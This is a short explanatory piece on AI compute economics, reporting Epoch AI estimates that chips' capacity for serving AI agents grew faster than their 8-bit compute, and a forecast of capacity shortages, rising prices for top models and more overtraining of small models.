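Chips are improving faster at serving AI agents than at arithmetic. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of 8-bit compute could serve about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

The capacity figure estimates how much agent work the chips could do, not how much of their time companies give to it, so it doesn't show that companies moved money from training to inference. As with other price differences, cheaper inference doesn't change the best split of spending at a constant exchange rate.

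Demand may use up the new capacity anyway. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected a shortage soon if trends continued, especially for agents that work with long contexts. It predicted that prices for the most capable models would rise and that everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper ones. Developers would then have reason to overtrain small models even further, into the range where extra training saves less and less inference compute and the formula gives training a smaller share of the budget.
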